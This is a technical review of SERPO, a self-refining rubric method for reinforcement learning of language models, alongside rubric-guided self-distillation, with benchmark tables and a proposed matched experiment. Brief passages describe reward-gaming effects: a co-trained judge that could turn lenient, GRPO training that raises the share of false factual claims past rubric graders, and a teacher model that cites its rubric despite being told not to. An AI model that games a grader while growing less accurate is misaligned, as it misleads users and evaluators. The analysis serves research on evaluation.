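SERPO uses three copies of one model. The first writes answers and learns from them. The other two keep the starting weights and serve as the rubric writer and the judge. For each request, the loop runs as follows:

1. The rubric writer reads the request and writes up to eight criteria, some describing merits and some describing faults.
2. The learning model writes eight answers.
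3. The judge checks every answer against every criterion, and a program turns the verdicts into a score for each answer.
4. The program stores one good, one normal and one bad answer, and keeps those from the last three visits to the request.
5. On every third visit, the rubric writer reads the stored answers and proposes up to five criteria that explain why some are better.
6. The program reweights the criteria and drops those that repeatedly fail to separate good answers from bad ones.
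7. The program scores the eight answers again with the new rubric, and GRPO updates the learning model's weights.

One pass through all the requests is an epoch, and the main runs lasted 30 epochs.

The criteria are yes/no items, but the score for each item is a probability. The judge writes an explanation and then "true" or "false", and the program reads how likely the judge was to write each word:

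$$q=\frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true})+p(\text{false})}$$

For a fault, the score is 1 − q. Two answers that both pass an item can therefore score 0.95 and 0.60 rather than tie. When Wang and colleagues used yes/no verdicts instead, the smaller model's final HealthBench score fell from 49.83 to 46.73.

The program chooses the three answers that maximise the product of the gaps between their scores. Suppose the best answer scores 0.9, the worst 0.3, and two others 0.6 and 0.5. If the normal answer is the one that scored 0.6, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.054. If it is the one that scored 0.5, the product is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.048, so the program stores the answer that scored 0.6.

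The weight of a criterion depends on

$$d=4\,\mathrm{Var}(z)\times\max\left(0,\frac{C-D}{P}\right)$$

Here z is the criterion's score on the stored answers, and P is the number of pairs of answers from different groups, which is 27 when the store is full. C is the number of pairs in which the answer from the better group scored clearly higher, and D is the number in which it scored clearly lower. The first factor is variance weighting, which can give too much weight to random verdicts. The second factor corrects for this, because random verdicts favour the worse answer about as often as the better one.

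The correction is partly circular, though, because the same judge and rubric sorted the answers into groups. This makes it easier for the loop to refine a rubric than to reverse it. Suppose the rubric for the water notice rewards giving a telephone number, and this puts the notice with the invented number in the good group. A new criterion that penalises invented numbers would then contradict the order of the groups, and the program would give it the minimum weight.

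In one of Wang and colleagues' examples of this sharpening, a woman in the third trimester of pregnancy writes that her headaches won't go away. The first rubric had broad criteria, such as recommending that she see a clinician. The good and normal answers both did that, but only the good one recommended a same-day assessment, so the rubric writer added urgency to the rubric. Later it added checks of blood pressure and urine protein, which the normal answer had omitted.

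### Scores with frozen and updated weights

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning modes off, on 500 HealthBench conversations and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. An outside grader, GPT-5.1, scored the responses with each benchmark's official rubrics, which SERPO never had access to.

In the frozen conditions, the model's weights stayed fixed, and it saw a self-written rubric before it answered. The rubric either stayed as first written or improved through the loop. The last row of the table uses the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and the official rubric instead of the self-written one.

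| Condition | Weights | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | Qwen3.5-9B, HealthBench | Qwen3.5-9B, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | frozen | 32.30 | 57.29 | 44.68 | 68.62 |
| Fixed rubric as guidance | frozen | 27.13 | 58.20 | 39.42 | 63.77 |
| Improving rubric as guidance | frozen | 32.06 | 65.51 | 44.18 | 70.77 |
| Improving rubric as reward (SERPO) | updated | 49.83 | 77.60 | 65.31 | 83.18 |
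| Official rubric and stronger judge | updated | 56.14 | 82.73 | 68.41 | 90.21 |

A fixed rubric lowered the score in three of the four settings. Improving the rubric added 5 to 7 points, which on HealthBench only returned the frozen models to their starting scores. On ResearchQA, the smaller model ended 8 points above its starting score. Updating the weights then added 12 to 21 points.

In another HealthBench run, Qwen3-4B trained with a fixed rubric scored 43.54. Updating the weights added 16.4 points with a fixed rubric and 17.8 with an improving one. Improving the rubric added 4.9 points with frozen weights and 6.3 with updated ones. Doing both added about as much as the sum of the separate gains, and most of the improvement came from updating the weights.

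Training without a rubric can also raise scores a lot. Wang and colleagues rewarded answers for making claims that appeared in at least half of 16 sampled answers. This raised Qwen3-4B to 43.71 on HealthBench, about the same as training with the fixed rubric. A vote on only the main recommendation of each answer reached just 34.27, so training on the test requests isn't enough by itself to reach the higher score. To beat the detailed consensus, a self-written checklist has to improve during training.

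### Moving rubric guidance into the weights

The frozen conditions borrow from a training method. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, used two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays frozen and sees the rubric, while the student sees only the request. The student writes an answer, and at every token the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token would be given the rubric. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

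$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,R,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the request, R is the rubric, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and y with the subscript <t is the part of the answer already written. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. The method needs no judge because the rubric affects training only through the teacher's prompt.

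Wang and colleagues used only the teacher's side of self-distillation, a frozen model with a rubric in its prompt, so their scores from the frozen model don't test self-distillation itself. Their model also wrote its own rubrics, whereas Rezaei and colleagues used the rubrics that came with a dataset of medical and science questions. The table gives the gains from the dataset's rubrics in percentage points, first with the rubric in a frozen model's prompt and then after training, when the model answers new questions without it.

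| Model | Medical, rubric in prompt | Medical, after training | Science, rubric in prompt | Science, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 11.9 | 35.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 46.2 | 7.5 | 35.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 43.1 | 7.9 | 32.1 | 4.3 |

Training kept about 20 percent of the gain on medical questions and 11 percent on science. These percentages are rough because Rezaei and colleagues used different questions and graders to measure the gains with frozen and with updated weights. Still, most of the benefit clearly disappeared when the rubric was removed.

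The content of the rubrics suggests why. One question is about the symptoms of thyrotoxic periodic paralysis, a rare muscle disorder. Its rubric has 30 criteria, one of which is that the answer mentions that the disorder mostly affects younger men and is more common in Asian, Hispanic or Polynesian populations. As in RefineBench, a model with that criterion in its prompt can copy the fact, so part of the gain of 31 to 46 points comes from copying. Training can teach the model to mention who a disease affects, but not which populations to name for a different disease.

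This probably explains why guidance helped so much in one study and hurt in the other. A self-written rubric adds no facts, and its few items may distract the model from those in the official rubric. Two other studies fit this explanation, since their criteria could include points the model might otherwise have missed. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that frozen models improved on difficult HealthBench requests when they could repeatedly call a tool that supplied rubric guidance drawn from clinicians' preferences. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also reports better answers with its rubrics in the prompt.

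Self-distillation did about as well as ordinary rubric training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Across the dataset's own test and one outside test per field, it gained 6.1 points on medicine and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most of the runs used a single random seed, and Rezaei and colleagues treat gaps of under one point as ties. The methods differed more in how much generation and judging they required. GRPO generated 16 answers to each question in every epoch and needed about a million judge calls for the medical questions alone, while self-distillation generated one answer and needed no judge calls. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO did better on science, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 39.2 percent with GRPO and 35.9 percent with self-distillation.

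For models that reason before answering, Rezaei and colleagues trained the student only on the teacher's final answers. The teacher's prompt forbade mentioning the rubric in the answer, but its reasoning referred openly to the rubric in more than 70 percent of medical cases. A student trained on that reasoning would learn to cite criteria it had never seen.

### Transfer to other tests and answer length

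SERPO trains the model on the same requests later used to test it. No answers leak into training, but the model gets 240 attempts at each request over 30 epochs. Tests on other material help show how much of the gain generalizes. The table gives the scores on those tests before and after SERPO training, with no further training on the new material.

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
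|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | MedQA | 53.81 → 54.73 | 69.84 → 71.32 |
| HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | 59.82 → 62.50 | 69.27 → 74.18 |
| ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | 53.03 → 59.09 | 70.20 → 72.22 |
| ResearchQA | RaR-Science | 67.29 → 68.12 | 77.87 → 79.93 |

All eight scores rose, by 2.6 points on average, compared with 18.3 points on the training requests. A program scores MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, which are multiple-choice tests, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. The tiny gain on MedQA suggests that training on HealthBench added little medical knowledge and mostly changed what the model included in its answers.

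SERPO also beat training with the official rubric and stronger judge on all eight transfer scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the official rubric fits the model more closely to one benchmark. The reported standard deviations are usually below one point, but they cover only repeated evaluations of the trained models, and a second training run could easily change the smaller differences.

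A run that trained on the two benchmarks in turn gives a better estimate of transfer. After 30 epochs on HealthBench alone, Qwen3-4B's ResearchQA score had risen from 57.29 to 63.99, a gain about a third as large as the 20.3 points it got from training on ResearchQA itself. Over the next 30 epochs on ResearchQA, its HealthBench score rose from 48.51 to 51.35 without any more HealthBench requests. The model evidently learned something general about writing long answers. The other two-thirds of the ResearchQA gain could reflect skill with scholarly questions or practice on those particular questions.

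Testing on held-out requests from the same benchmark would separate the two. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others. Rubricon's rubrics gave higher scores than RRD's at every checkpoint they evaluated, but the same model was both the judge in training and the final grader.

Longer answers don't explain SERPO's gains. Across three medical tests, Qwen3-4B's answers were 1.31 times their original length with an improving rubric and frozen weights, and 1.38 times with SERPO, yet the HealthBench scores differed by almost 18 points. Training with a fixed rubric made answers 2.29 times as long but scored lower than SERPO. A fixed rubric may encourage the model to keep adding material for the same items, whereas the loop drops an item once it no longer distinguishes between the answers.

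### A model judged by its earlier copy

SERPO's judge is the model itself before training, yet the trained model's answers still improved a lot when GPT-5.1 graded them, so self-grading doesn't prevent real gains. Depending on the model and benchmark, SERPO achieved between 67 and 87 percent of the improvement from training with the official rubric and a stronger judge. The shortfall probably overstates the harm from self-grading, because that comparison changes both the judge and the rubric, and the official rubric also determines the final score. A run with the stronger judge and the self-written rubric would isolate the judge's effect.

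This result is compatible with the evidence on self-preference because, as in best-of-n selection, one model writes all the answers that the judge compares. Using probabilities also reduces the harm from leniency, since a judge that passes nearly every item may still assign lower probabilities to the unmet ones. The judge's blind spots remain a problem, though.

The judge also has to stay fixed, so that it can't become more lenient as the model learns which responses score well. When Wang and colleagues trained the judge as well, the HealthBench score was 43.22 instead of 49.83. Training the rubric writer gave 43.82.

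Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the rubric writer in *EvoRubrics* and report better results than with fixed rubrics. They reward the writer partly for how much its rubric helps the model revise an answer, as scored on a reference rubric. This gives the writer an outside standard, which SERPO's trained version may have lacked. Training a writer to produce checklists that are useful for refinement is also rare. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in training and also graded the final answers, so the reported gains may partly reflect that model's preferences.

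GPT-5.1 is a single grader, and it can miss false statements that no rubric item covers. Rezaei and colleagues checked for such statements in medical answers by Qwen2.5-7B. During GRPO training, the number of factual claims per answer rose from 16 to 38, and the share that GPT-5.4 labeled false rose from 30.5 to 45.1 percent. With self-distillation, the share rose only to 35.1 percent. GPT-5.4 labeled the claims without looking anything up, so these figures are approximate. Wang and colleagues report no such check for SERPO, and part of its 17.5-point gain on HealthBench could have come with more false claims.

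### What a matched comparison would need

The frozen conditions in SERPO guide the first draft. They don't revise it to fix failed items or select among samples, so the table doesn't show how training compares with either procedure. The run with the improving rubric must already have sampled and scored answers to update the rubric, eight per visit and 240 in total for each request. Returning the highest-scoring one would have been best-of-240 selection, with no further sampling.

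The formula for the expected gain gives a rough estimate of what selecting the best of 240 responses might achieve. The expected maximum of 240 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.8, so matching SERPO's 17.5-point gain on HealthBench would require ρσ to be about 6.3 points. Zhang and colleagues' selection results implied about 8, although their judges had the dataset's own rubrics. The formula is least reliable for such extreme samples, but selection could plausibly have matched training.

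Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, shows how to match the budgets by giving GPT-OSS-120B 320 samples across five GPU programming tasks for either selection or training. Best-of-64 found a correct program that ran faster than the baseline on all five tasks. Of the best trained checkpoint's samples, 30.6 percent were correct and faster than the baseline, compared with 53.3 percent of single samples from the model without the extra training. The procedure for choosing the best checkpoint could also have chosen the untrained one, so the two percentages probably come from different measurements. The training lasted at most five steps, and running the code gave a more exact score than any checklist judge can.

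Longer training may do better. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trained a model on a single problem for about 50 steps, for a few hundred dollars, and obtained faster GPU code than the best human entry. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), where models write code that draws pictures, selection from an early checkpoint would need, by extrapolation, between 1 million and 100 million samples to match later checkpoints. A comparison at one budget can therefore mislead, so an experiment should measure each method at several budgets, for example 4, 16, 64 and 240 answers per request.

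The checklist experiment would start every method from the same model. The model would write one checklist per request before any answers exist, and all the methods would use that list and the same frozen judge.

| Method | Use of the checklist | Answer that the outside grader scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | none | first draft |
| Guidance | in the prompt from the start | first draft |
| Refinement | failed items return to the model | version with the highest checklist score |
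| Best-of-n selection | the judge scores all the samples | sample with the highest checklist score |
| Training | the judge's scores become rewards | trained model's first draft, without the checklist |

All the revisions should start from the same drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) does this for 254 HealthBench questions. A model revises one fixed draft per question using self-criticism, a generated rubric or the physicians' rubric. Adding the physicians' rubric to the full experiment would show how much each method loses when the model has to write its own criteria. A second set of runs could let the checklists improve, as in SERPO, as long as every method gets the improved version.

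The outside grader should come from another model family and use criteria the judge was not given, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Each training run should be repeated with several random seeds. The trained model's KL divergence from the original is also worth reporting, to show whether training changed the output distribution more than selection did for the same gain in quality.

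Half of the requests should stay out of training. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits HealthBench into 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. On the requests used in training, every method can use the same amount of computation per request. On the others, the trained model writes a single answer, and the experimenter has to decide how to spread the training computation across requests.

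Whether training or an inference-time method uses less compute depends on how many requests the model will serve. If training takes C units of compute and the inference-time method adds s units per request, training uses less in total after C/s requests. In SERPO's HealthBench run, the model wrote 120,000 answers, 240 for each of 500 requests. Best-of-8 selection writes seven extra answers per request, so it would add 120,000 answers after about 17,000 requests. This estimate counts only writing and judging the answers. Training also uses compute to update the weights and maintain the rubrics, so the real break-even point would come later.
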